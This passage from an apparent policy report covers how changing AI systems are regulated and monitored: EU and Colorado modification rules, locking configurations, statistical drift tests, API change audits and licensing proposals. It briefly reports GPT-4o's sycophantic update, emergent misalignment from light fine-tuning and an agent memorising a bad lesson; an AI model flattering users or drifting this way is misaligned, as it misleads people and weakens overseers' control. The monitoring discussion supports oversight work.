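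A broad assessment also takes more work. A provider that wants to cover three models, four prompts and ten cut-offs has 120 combinations to consider. Software can run most of the tests, but people have to decide what counts as an acceptable result. The provider also can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. For AI in regulated products, an outside body's certificate can last up to five years, much longer than vendors keep some models available.

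A provider could instead plan a procedure, such as accepting any new model that passes a fixed set of tests. The Act doesn't make clear whether this is enough, which may be the most important question for the guidelines to answer.

So the view is right about limited changes that a provider can test in advance, such as a range of cut-offs or a routine guideline revision, but it is much less convincing for an unspecified future model. Broad planning also benefits customers, because a hospital that stays within an assessed range of prompts doesn't risk becoming the provider.

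Several minor updates could still add up to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests checking for this periodically, but warns that the checks would add to providers' costs. Systems assessed by an outside body already face something similar because their certificates expire, but a recruiting tool that its provider assessed internally has no such certificate.

### Why the rules for models ignore prompts

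The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, roughly its term for foundation models. CERRE cites Commission guidelines from July 2025, under which a company that modifies someone else's model may become its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most powerful models.)

The guidelines use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, as an indicative measure. A modification normally counts if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵. A supplier that fine-tunes the model with 10²¹ operations uses about 0.003% of the original compute, far below the threshold.

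Editing a prompt uses no training compute at all. Rebuilding a retrieval index takes some calculation, but it doesn't train the general-purpose model. The same is true of saving a memory or connecting a tool. The rules for systems and models can therefore give opposite answers about one edit:

| Edit | Can it make the editor the provider of a high-risk system? | Can it make the editor the provider of a model? |
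|---|---|---|
| A prompt that turns a chatbot into a recruiting tool | Yes, because the purpose changes | No |
| A new guideline in the assistant's index | Yes, if it is unplanned and affects compliance | No |
| Light fine-tuning | Yes, on the same conditions | Probably not |
| Retraining with half the original compute | Yes, on the same conditions | Probably |

This division makes sense if the model rules are meant to cover companies that create what is effectively a new model. But compute is a poor measure of how much behavior changes, since a little training can cause emergent misalignment.

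The general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary code that also dates from July 2025, covers the possibility that a model becomes riskier without new training. Its safety chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, who report their risk assessments to the Commission's AI Office. Under the chapter, they should update the report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through access to additional tools or more inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. But these commitments apply to the model's provider, so a hospital supplier that adds a tool to a rented model doesn't take them on.

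### Colorado's narrower rule

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. An amendment to the bill from the Colorado General Assembly (2024) defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. The law had an exception for planned learning much like the EU's. However, a marked-up copy from the software industry group BSA (2024) shows that the deployer (the organization using the system) or its contractor had to determine the change in advance, while in the EU the provider does so.

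None of this took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before the original law's start date. The replacement covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Developers' duties under it begin on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), so as of December 2026 developers have no duties under either version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law.

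The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the phrase "intentional and substantial modification" but redefines it as a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. The definition no longer mentions discrimination or includes an exception for planned learning. That exception may have become unnecessary, because a system that learns without changing its use wouldn't meet the new definition.

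Changes to performance now belong to a separate category, the "material update". A material update is a new version of a tool, including its model parameters and default settings, that the developer should know is likely to materially affect relevant outputs or the stated use. Routine maintenance and bug fixes that have no such effect are excluded.

For CERRE's recruiting tool, the EU and Colorado tests would probably give these results:

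| Edit | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer lowers the cut-off | Substantial if unplanned and compliance is affected | Neither category, since the use is the same and the developer issued no update |
| The vendor changes the default cut-off | Same test | Material update if it is likely to affect the rankings |
| The vendor replaces the model | Same test | Material update if it is likely to affect the rankings |
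| The retailer also ranks staff for promotion | Substantial if unplanned, because the purpose changes | Intentional and substantial modification |

The consequences are much lighter in Colorado. A developer must notify its customers of modifications and material updates within a reasonable time, and keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new law dropped the earlier requirements for risk management and impact assessments, so an edit doesn't require a new impact assessment. The law exempts FDA-regulated medical devices from most of its requirements.

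A rejected applicant can ask for the tool's name and any version number. These details would help to trace a model that the vendor had replaced, but they wouldn't show whether the retailer had changed a cut-off on the settings page.

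## How can an operator keep such a system fixed, or detect that it has changed?

An operator can keep nearly every part of the system fixed by running the model on its own servers, turning off memory, and storing copies of its prompts, documents and tools. An operator that rents its model depends on the vendor to keep some parts fixed, so it also has to test for changes. These tests find large changes at a modest cost but often miss small or rare ones.

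### Fixing every part

| Part | How to fix it | Main cost | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run an open-weight model, or name a snapshot | Servers and staff, or retesting when the vendor retires the snapshot | With a snapshot, the vendor's hardware, software and safety filters |
| Serving software | Freeze it, along with the hardware, and use a batch-invariant mode | Slower answers and delayed security fixes | Rounding, once the hardware needs replacing |
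| Prompts and settings | Store every version and review every edit | Slower corrections | What users type |
| Documents | Freeze the collection, the embedding model and the search settings together | Outdated guidelines | Results from live web searches |
| Memory | Turn it off, or restore a saved state before each session | The system stops learning from experience | The context within a session |
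| Tools | Record versions and descriptions, and run local copies where possible | Maintenance | Live data, and code on other people's servers |
| Router | Send every request to one named model | A higher price or weaker answers | Rerouting by the vendor's safety checks |

Keeping the system fixed between releases is more practical than freezing all of it permanently, because new guidelines and security fixes keep coming. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends that each clinical release have a locked model version and a record of the data and software behind it. Laboratories should reassess performance whenever they change a threshold or the way data reaches the model.

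The operator can also test each release before anyone relies on it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose written rules for how the model may behave, tests grouped by type of risk, and a gate that blocks an update until it passes. For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests running the system alongside existing work at first and recording its answers without acting on them. Both methods suit the hospital's own edits. But if a vendor changes something but keeps the same model name, nurses may get the new answers before anyone has tested them.

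### One record for every answer

The hospital needs a release record that lists the model snapshot, serving software, prompts, settings, document collection, embedding model, tools and routing rule. Software can turn the list and the files it refers to into a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one letter.

The log entry for each answer then needs to include the fingerprint and everything that differs between requests: the conversation, the retrieved passages, the saved notes, the tool results and the model that answered. With this log, the hospital could trace Wednesday's "three days" to the revised guideline and Friday's guessed interval to the sentence that an administrator had deleted from the prompt.

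Sending all requests through one place makes this easier. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Safe Secure Medical AI Platform* describes a gateway that handles every request to a language model and keeps the logs together, whichever vendor supplies the model. The logs contain patient information, so the hospital has to protect them.

An operator can log only what the vendor discloses. In *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*, Harada (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.4 through its consumer interface, which showed no stable build number and offered no control over temperature or seed. A product name alone is a poor record because it can refer to several snapshots of a model. In *Same Name, Moving Target* (2026), Zhang criticizes a review of mental health research for not accounting for the different snapshots called "GPT-4".

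### Record-keeping at Duke

Duke University's health system keeps many of these records for Scout, a tool that answers questions about one patient's chart and cites the source of each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks between September 2025 and August 2026. Scout kept no memory between tasks.

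Users can save a prompt for reuse under its own identifier. Whenever someone runs a saved prompt, Duke logs the response, citations, cost, response time and any feedback. These logs let Duke re-evaluate the prompt after a model change and find the users a defect might have affected.

In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses described in sentences and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Duke told the model to copy medication information word for word and not to calculate doses, and later added this rule to Scout's system prompt. In May, Duke found that a search component could fail partway through a task and leave the model to answer without evidence. Duke then moved the check for evidence to just before the final answer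 and added two tests that run before every deployment.

Duke requires more evidence as more people use a saved prompt. For a trial with up to about five users, the prompt must be tested on at least five patient cases and succeed in more than 85% of them on accuracy, completeness and relevance. With five cases, that means all of them, but a prompt that is accurate 80% of the time would still pass a five-case test on accuracy about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Prompts approved for everyone also get continuing automated checks, but only 2 of the 752 saved prompts had completed that approval.

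The study doesn't report whether Scout's accuracy changed over time. It shows that a large hospital system can keep detailed records, but not how well those records reveal drift.

Stanford Health Care also monitors its AI systems after release. In *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) explain that each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. They say that effort and cost are obstacles for hospitals with limited resources. Such plans seem to be rare. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a post-release surveillance plan.

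### How many questions a test needs

An operator can detect changes by asking the system a fixed set of questions once to set a baseline and again later, much as hospital laboratories check their analyzers by running control samples with known values. The wording of the test has to stay fixed too, because it can affect the answers. When Harada changed the broader framing of a set of comparison questions, 3 of 36 answers reversed.

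Suppose the assistant's accuracy was p₁ at release and is p₂ now. The number of independent questions needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% for a test that looks for changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (its power). For a fall from 95% to 92%, n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,060 questions per version.

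| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Questions per version |
|---|---|
| 94% | About 8,200 |
| 92% | About 1,060 |
| 90% | About 430 |
| 85% | About 140 |

The questions have to be independent, so asking 53 questions 20 times each isn't enough. Ten questions about the same guideline may also fail together.

If both versions answer the same questions, the operator can detect a change with fewer questions by comparing only the results that differ. Suppose 4% of answers go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. Accuracy then falls by three points, and a paired test needs only about 430 questions to detect the drop.

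Running the questions through a complete system can be expensive. Scout's model cost averaged $0.25 per task in the 30 days to September 23, 2026. At that price, running 1,060 questions would cost about $265 each time, or about $97,000 a year if done every night, excluding grading. Duke's estimated model cost for all the real tasks in the study was about $131,000, much of it at higher prices.

### False alarms from nightly tests

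Innolitics' *FDA Strategy for Foundation Models, Gen AI, LLMs, AI Scribes, and Beyond* (2024) describes a proposed nightly test for software that labels CT scans from their text descriptions. The software uses a Llama model on a cloud service, and the test is meant to detect whether the provider has changed the model. It uses sets of 200 and 2,000 cases and requires sensitivity (the share of true labels the software finds) and specificity (the share of false labels it rejects) to exceed 90%. The proposal contains no results.

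A fixed pass mark causes few false alarms if the system normally scores well above it. But the system would still pass if its score fell from 95% to 92%, so this test is better for checking that performance stays within limits than for detecting a change.

A test for any change has the opposite problem of raising too many false alarms. If the hospital runs one every night at the 5% level and nothing changes, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran an ordinary 5% test after every new observation and got a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

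The hospital could correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. At 0.05/365, or about 0.014% per night, the chance of any false alarm in a year is at most 5%. However, the hospital would need about 2,900 questions a night to keep an 80% chance of detecting the three-point fall on a given night. It could instead repeat the test on a reserve set of questions after each alarm, and investigate only if both tests fail. This leaves about one false alarm a year (18 × 0.05), but the chance of catching the fall on a given night drops to 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

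### Tests that allow constant checking

A sequential test accumulates evidence with each answer, and the operator can check it at any time. Suppose the hospital knows that its assistant was 95% accurate and wants to detect a fall to 92%. It starts with a score of 1, then multiplies the score by 0.92/0.95 after each correct answer and by 0.08/0.05 after each wrong one. Each ratio is the probability of that result at 92% accuracy divided by its probability at 95%.

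If accuracy is still 95%, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.92/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.08/0.05) = 0.92 + 0.08 = 1

so the score isn't expected to grow. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the score ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20, however often the hospital looks. If accuracy has fallen to 92% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 400 answers on average. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses scores of this kind and raises an alarm when one reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate.

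This simple version reacts slowly if the change comes late. After 1,000 answers at 95% accuracy, the score would typically be about 0.001 and would need more than 800 answers at 92% just to return to 1. The auditing paper therefore adds change-point methods, which combine scores that start at different times.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the data that may not hold in practice. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied a type of sequential detector to real forecasting data, and the detector raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends counting a detector's alarms on clean data before relying on its guarantee.

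### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Accuracy can stay the same when the model changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that benchmark scores barely distinguish a model from a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. Detecting such a change requires comparing the text the two models generate.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a question about two samples. One comes from a trusted reference, such as the published weights or the same service at an earlier date, and the other comes from the service under test. Their best test uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

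MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average. The function k counts the positions at which two texts match. The MMD is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as answers within each sample resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other sample.

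For example, suppose the reference always answers "two days before", while the service gives that answer half the time and "ask a pharmacist" the other half. Two reference answers have the same word in all 3 positions. Two service answers match in 1.5 positions on average, as do a reference answer and a service answer. The MMD is therefore 3 + 1.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.5. To test whether chance could explain this value, the auditor can pool the two samples, split them at random many times, and check how often a split gives a value at least this large.

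In simulations with an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave different distributions of answers from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and adds that the company didn't see the results before publication.)

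A flagged service isn't necessarily worse. On programming problems, larger MMD values only moderately predicted larger differences in accuracy.

### Cheaper audits since 2025

An audit that costs under $1 becomes expensive if an operator runs it every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method, which sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the method compares their averages over many requests.

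One study monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, about one for every 14 months that a service was monitored. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of them. None of the providers contacted confirmed a change. Two wouldn't share details and two didn't reply, so it is unknown how many of the 37 were real.

Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, which connects users to many vendors, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It uses prompts for which two candidates for the first token are so nearly tied that the reply varies even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing.

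The method asks five such prompts three times each. If every tie were exact, an unchanged model would give the same token all three times on every prompt in only about one in 1,000 tests. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them: the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

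The table compares hourly checks, with costs based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The detection score is the chance that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost per year | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Answers | $332 | 0.88 |
| Comparing texts, as Gao and colleagues do | Answers | $146 | 0.67 |
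| Tracking log probabilities | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Prompts with tied tokens | Answers at temperature 0 | $2.20 | 0.9 |

The last score comes from a separate experiment with more models. The method also probably won't work well on models that don't let users set the temperature, as is now the case for some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

These cheap audits can detect a change, but not its cause or whether it matters. A changed reply to "x" doesn't show whether the system's answers about blood thinners have changed. The audits also bypass the hospital's own prompts, documents and memory. They are probably best used as a trigger, so that the hospital runs its expensive clinical questions only after an audit detects a change or the hospital makes an edit itself.

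### What monitoring misses

Small tests often miss rare harms. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 2,000 questions, a 1,060-question test has about a 59% chance of producing no dangerous answers. Detecting an increase from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000 would take about 47,000 questions per version. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends monitoring a model by capability, because separate checks of discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions reveal only scattered problems.

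Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so operators often use another language model as the judge. The vendor can change the judge too, so a lower score may mean that the assistant got worse or that the judge got stricter. To tell which changed, Li has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of old answers that people have already graded. These answers stay the same when the assistant changes, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt instead, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs.

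Even this check covers only the kinds of case in the fixed set. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) advises adding clinicians' reviews of new cases, since the mix of patients may have changed.

The test questions can go out of date as well. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) points out that real questions often differ greatly from test questions, and that people change how they write prompts as they gain experience. The correct answers can also change. After the pharmacy's revision, a test that still expects "two days" would mark the right answer wrong. The hospital therefore has to keep versions of its test set, and it can't directly compare scores across versions.

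Memory makes the problem larger because it gives each nurse a slightly different assistant. The hospital could copy a sample of real memories and run the test on the copies, with memory updates turned off. If 5% of nurses have unhelpful memories, a random sample of 60 nurses has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A few dozen questions per nurse would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 99% to 60%. Detecting a fall from 95% to 92% for a single nurse would take about 1,060 questions per nurse, or 63,600 answers for all 60 in one round of testing.

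## What has been proposed in place of the locked-versus-adaptive distinction?

Researchers have proposed four main replacements: assessing the whole workplace around the software, letting the software change while evaluating it throughout, starting from what people use it for, and licensing it like a clinician. Others would keep the lock but extend it beyond the weights to the prompts, documents and tools. Nearly all of this work is about medicine. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper includes some of the same ideas.

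### Assess the workplace as well as the software

*The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) argues that regulators should assess systems instead of products. A system in this sense includes the staff who enter the data, the doctors who react to the output and the insurers who decide what to pay for, so it can change even if the algorithm stays locked.

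Gerke and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the FDA's 2019 paper, in which software warns staff that a patient is about to become unstable. A retrained version has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate but gives its warning 15 minutes before the problem starts. The new version is clearly better on stored recordings, but on a ward, the longer gap between the alarm and the emergency might lead staff to doubt the alarms and ignore more of them. They also cite a study in which doctors who used software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms did no better than before, and in some ways did worse.

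Under the fullest version of the proposal, a regulator might authorize the software one hospital at a time, after examining each hospital's staffing, training and workflow, and then reassess it periodically. The UK's fertility regulator similarly licenses individual clinics to perform mitochondrial replacement.

This approach would take a lot of work, and it would require the FDA to examine the practice of medicine, which the agency traditionally stays out of. Gerke and colleagues concede that the full version is out of reach for today's regulators and might discourage innovation. They suggest partial steps, such as testing how staff react to the output, requiring training, and reviewing usage statistics for drift in how people make decisions. They compare adopting such a tool to hiring an employee, whom the hospital would keep evaluating after the first day. The partial steps are realistic,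 but most of them check typical users, so they could miss a problem specific to one hospital.

### Let the system change and keep measuring it

Rosenthal and colleagues use the term "linear model" for the usual approach, in which a developer trains a model, freezes it, puts it into use and monitors it. Under their alternative, "dynamic deployment", training, use and monitoring happen at the same time. The hospital collects feedback, such as readmissions within 30 days, the time doctors spend on each note, and experts' reviews of the output. Its engineers or automatic procedures then respond by fine-tuning the model, rewriting prompts, switching vendors, changing the interface or retraining the users.

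Removing all the feedback loops from a dynamic deployment leaves the linear model, so locking becomes one setting among many. The approach also doesn't require anyone to work out how much each part contributes to the result, because if patients do worse, the system isn't working.

Rosenthal and colleagues point to a precedent in early-stage drug trials. For over 30 years, some of these trials have used incoming results to update the rule that assigns patients to treatments. The comparison supports learning during a trial, but such a rule can change only in ways the trial's designers specified, whereas a rewritten prompt can change an AI system's answers on any subject.

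*Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, raises the main ethical objection, that an update may put patients at risk before anyone has validated it. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, identify a practical problem: continuous monitoring is hard to automate because people have to evaluate long written answers. Outcomes can also arrive too late. If engineers edit a prompt every week, they will have changed it about four more times before they know the 30-day readmission rate for the first version's patients.

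Rosenthal and colleagues partly accept the objection about risk. They write that continual learning may do more harm than good in surgical robots or in systems that work without human supervision, and that image-based diagnosis has less to gain from it than note writing does. Image classifiers, the kind of device the FDA mostly had in mind in 2019, would therefore stay locked.

### Start from the uses the model acquires

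Under EU medical device law, manufacturers must state what a device is for, then estimate, reduce and monitor the risks of that use. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) call this "forward-walking" and argue that it doesn't work well for language models.

They imagine a tool that helps family doctors decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. The manufacturer intends it for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms. One doctor uploads an X-ray and asks about cancer, as intended. Another asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers. In practice, the tool now covers lung disease in general, though nobody has assessed it for that use.

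This makes the risks hard to estimate. Suppose the tool sometimes adds a symptom that isn't in the patient's notes. If manufacturers assume that every such error does the worst possible harm, the tool looks too dangerous to sell, but if they treat these errors as minor and unavoidable, they underestimate the danger. Human reviewers can train the model not to make plainly false statements, but a description of pneumonia can be medically correct and still be wrong for a patient who doesn't have it.

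The "backward-walking" alternative starts with what the model can do and what users ask of it. The manufacturer works out three things before settling on the intended use:

- which kinds of question the tool can handle, and how users should phrase them
- which risks remain for each task after the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify them
- which risks, such as invented facts, will persist in wide use and need constant monitoring

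For example, an invented symptom might be tolerable in a general list of risk factors but not in advice on whether to refer a patient.

One could object that doctors have long used drugs and devices off-label, for purposes the manufacturer never declared, and that a manufacturer that had to foresee every question would never finish. Onitiu and colleagues respond that their method adds to the current process and still ends with a stated intended use. That makes the method more manageable, although the manufacturer still has to decide when to stop exploring. They also acknowledge that the method depends on the developers of the underlying models providing more documentation.

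Their claim that a model may learn new symptoms and diseases during use applies only to some products, because a frozen model without memory retains nothing from one patient to the next. Their argument about doctors' questions holds for frozen models too, because new questions are enough to create new uses.

### License it like a clinician

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar to a medical license for generative AI, because the technology works across many medical fields while the FDA's software rules suit narrow tasks. A medical license certifies that a doctor has passed exams and supervised training, and a board can take it away. It doesn't certify that the doctor will give the same answer every time.

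A table published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, shows how their proposal matches each part of a clinician's career:

| Clinician | AI system |
|---|---|
| Board exams | Tests of predefined competencies |
| Residency | A supervised pilot at an accredited health system |
| Scope of practice | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy |
| Hospital privileges | A hospital committee approves local uses and can withdraw them |
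| Continuing education | A yearly repeat of updated tests, plus reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | A board can require fixes, or suspend or revoke the license |

In April 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a more specific version for AI that works with little or no supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman said the AI would have to match or beat the median recent human score on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. After a supervised period, it would get a one- or two-year license for a defined scope in one setting. For instance, it might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. Congress would create a federal office to run the scheme, with fees from developers.

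Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal also want oversight that resembles clinical training. Patel works for Google, which develops generative AI and so has a stake in the rules.

Exams are the weakest part of the analogy. *Passing is not entrusting* (Nica, Istrate and Povoa, 2026) is about certifying intensive care doctors, but its point also applies here. A language model can pass a medical exam, yet nobody can hold it accountable for a clinical decision. Supporters of licensing can reply that the exam is only the entry requirement, and that the supervised period tests the system on real patients. Bressman's group would also assign liability to people and companies, and would shift more of it to developers as the system gains autonomy.

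The analogy to a doctor's license also assumes that the license holder stays the same, but a vendor can replace the model behind an assistant within months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted only 14 months, less than the two-year term that Bergman would allow. A license would therefore have to name a version and a configuration, and specify which changes require a new test. A fault in a licensed model could also appear in hundreds of hospitals on the same day, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms that doctor's patients.

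Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, list further gaps. Someone would still have to centrally review a model's potential for harm before hospitals used it, liability remains a "thorny question", and it isn't clear that licensing boards could build the necessary expertise. They still consider the approach more flexible than current regulation.

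TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) summarizes an article in which Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues treat full licensing as a long-term option and voluntary alternative pathways as more realistic. A developer on such a pathway would accept continuing oversight based on real-world data, and a regulator could return the developer to the ordinary process for misconduct.

The UK may adopt a mixture of these ideas. In September 2026, an independent commission recommended that new AI models start under close supervision and tight limits, then gain fuller authorization if they perform well. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it also wants continuous monitoring to replace a single approval. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that regulators would be able to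 authorize future changes in advance. The government has promised a formal response to the recommendations.

### The case for keeping a lock

Freezing the weights has practical advantages that the critics tend to overlook. One is that the operator can return to an earlier version exactly. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic GPT-4o update within about a day because it still had the earlier weights. An operator can also save copies of a model that learns continuously, but each copy may have served only a few hours of traffic, so the operator would know much less about how it behaves.

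Frozen weights also make it easier to find the cause of a problem. If Grok's weights had been changing while xAI's engineers removed lines from its instructions, the engineers could not have told whether a deleted line or the latest training had changed Grok's behavior.

Locking the weights also prevents users from gradually retraining the model. OpenAI partly blamed GPT-4o's flattery on training with users' ratings, but that training took place before a release, when someone could have tested for the problem. If the model learned continuously, users' ratings would push it toward flattery every day, with no pre-release stage in which to test for it.

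*Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* makes a related proposal for systems that regulators assess before use. It credits the EU's approach with predictability, traceability and clear responsibility, which matter most when a system serves a whole population. It also notes the standard objection that slow approval can keep outdated models in clinical use. The paper therefore favors a compromise that permits limited updates and requires a record of each one. It proposes a shared list of permitted changes, such as recalibration, retraining and a new architecture. All three change the model, so the list would need more categories to cover an edited prompt or a saved memory.

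Without those categories, the defense of frozen weights is incomplete. The refund agent described earlier stored the bad lesson it learned from a customer's rating only as a note in its memory, so restoring old weights would not have erased it.

Some medical authors would therefore lock more of the system. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, calls for documented change control for updates to an agent's instructions, tools or knowledge sources. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (2026) compares model updates to changes in a hospital's drug formulary, its list of approved medicines. A new version would need tests against earlier results and a traceable approval, and "version changes cannot be silent". Hospitals already run formulary committees, so the procedure would be familiar. But a committee that meets monthly could delay an urgent guideline, and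 it can't approve a change that a vendor makes without telling anyone.

Developers can also lock only the parts of a system that most need it. *ClinAgent* (2026) describes software for processing clinical trial data in which fixed rules do the validated work, a language model does the more flexible reasoning, and a log records every tool call. Only the rules give the same output for the same input, as the FDA's 2019 definition of "locked" requires, so a person still has to check any decision that affects safety.

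### One triage assistant under every proposal

Suppose an emergency department uses an AI assistant that reads a nurse's notes on each new patient and suggests how urgently a doctor should see the patient. The assistant's weights are frozen, and the nurse makes the final decision. In October, the hospital turns on a memory that records how nurses correct the suggestions, and uploads a new guideline under which more patients with chest pain count as urgent.

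Each change causes a problem. On crowded nights, nurses often lower the urgency of older patients with vague symptoms because there are no free beds. The assistant saves these corrections and starts suggesting lower urgency for such patients on quiet nights too. The new guideline produces so many urgent ratings that some nurses stop taking them seriously.

| Proposal | What it would require | Who would do the work | What it could miss |
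|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the workplace | A study of how nurses react to more urgent ratings | The regulator, the supplier and the hospital | Bad notes that build up after the study |
| Dynamic deployment | Continuous tracking of patients' outcomes | The hospital's data team and the supplier | Harm to a small group, hidden in an average |
| Backward-walking | A new risk analysis of what nurses now ask the assistant to do | The supplier | Worse performance in the original use |
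| Licensing | New tests, a supervised period and local approval | A licensing board and a hospital committee | Effects of memory, if the tests use an empty one |
| Lock on weights only | Nothing, since no weight has changed | Nobody | Both problems |
| Lock on the full configuration | Tests and approval for the memory and the guideline before use | The supplier and a hospital committee | Changes in how nurses respond |

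Dynamic deployment seems best suited to catching the memory problem, but whether it does depends on what the hospital measures. If the affected older patients are 2% of arrivals, and the share the assistant rates too low doubles from 10% to 20%, the error rate across all patients rises by only 0.2 percentage points (0.02 × 0.10). If average waiting time is one of the feedback signals, the change might look like an improvement, and dynamic deployment could reinforce the error faster. To catch the problem, the hospital would have to track older patients separately.

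The full lock could prevent the problem if the hospital approved a fixed set of notes and turned off further saving. But the assistant would then also stop learning from useful corrections, and patients with chest pain would get the old advice until tests on the new guideline were finished.

Assessing the workplace is the most likely to reveal that nurses are ignoring urgent ratings, because the other proposals mostly examine the assistant's output, which is correct under the new guideline. Dynamic deployment might also reveal the problem through patients' outcomes, but not its cause.

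Most of these proposals give hospitals more work. The UK commission worries about overburdening frontline staff and suggests that contracts state which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital does. The burden is heaviest where staff are scarce. Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians, yet his plan needs clinicians to review the AI's cases during the supervised period. Bressman's group would solve the staffing problem for that period by running it at designated health systems with AI expertise. The rural clinic would still have to find someone to test the AI on its own patients, which Bergman insists every health system do because good results elsewhere don't guarantee good results locally.
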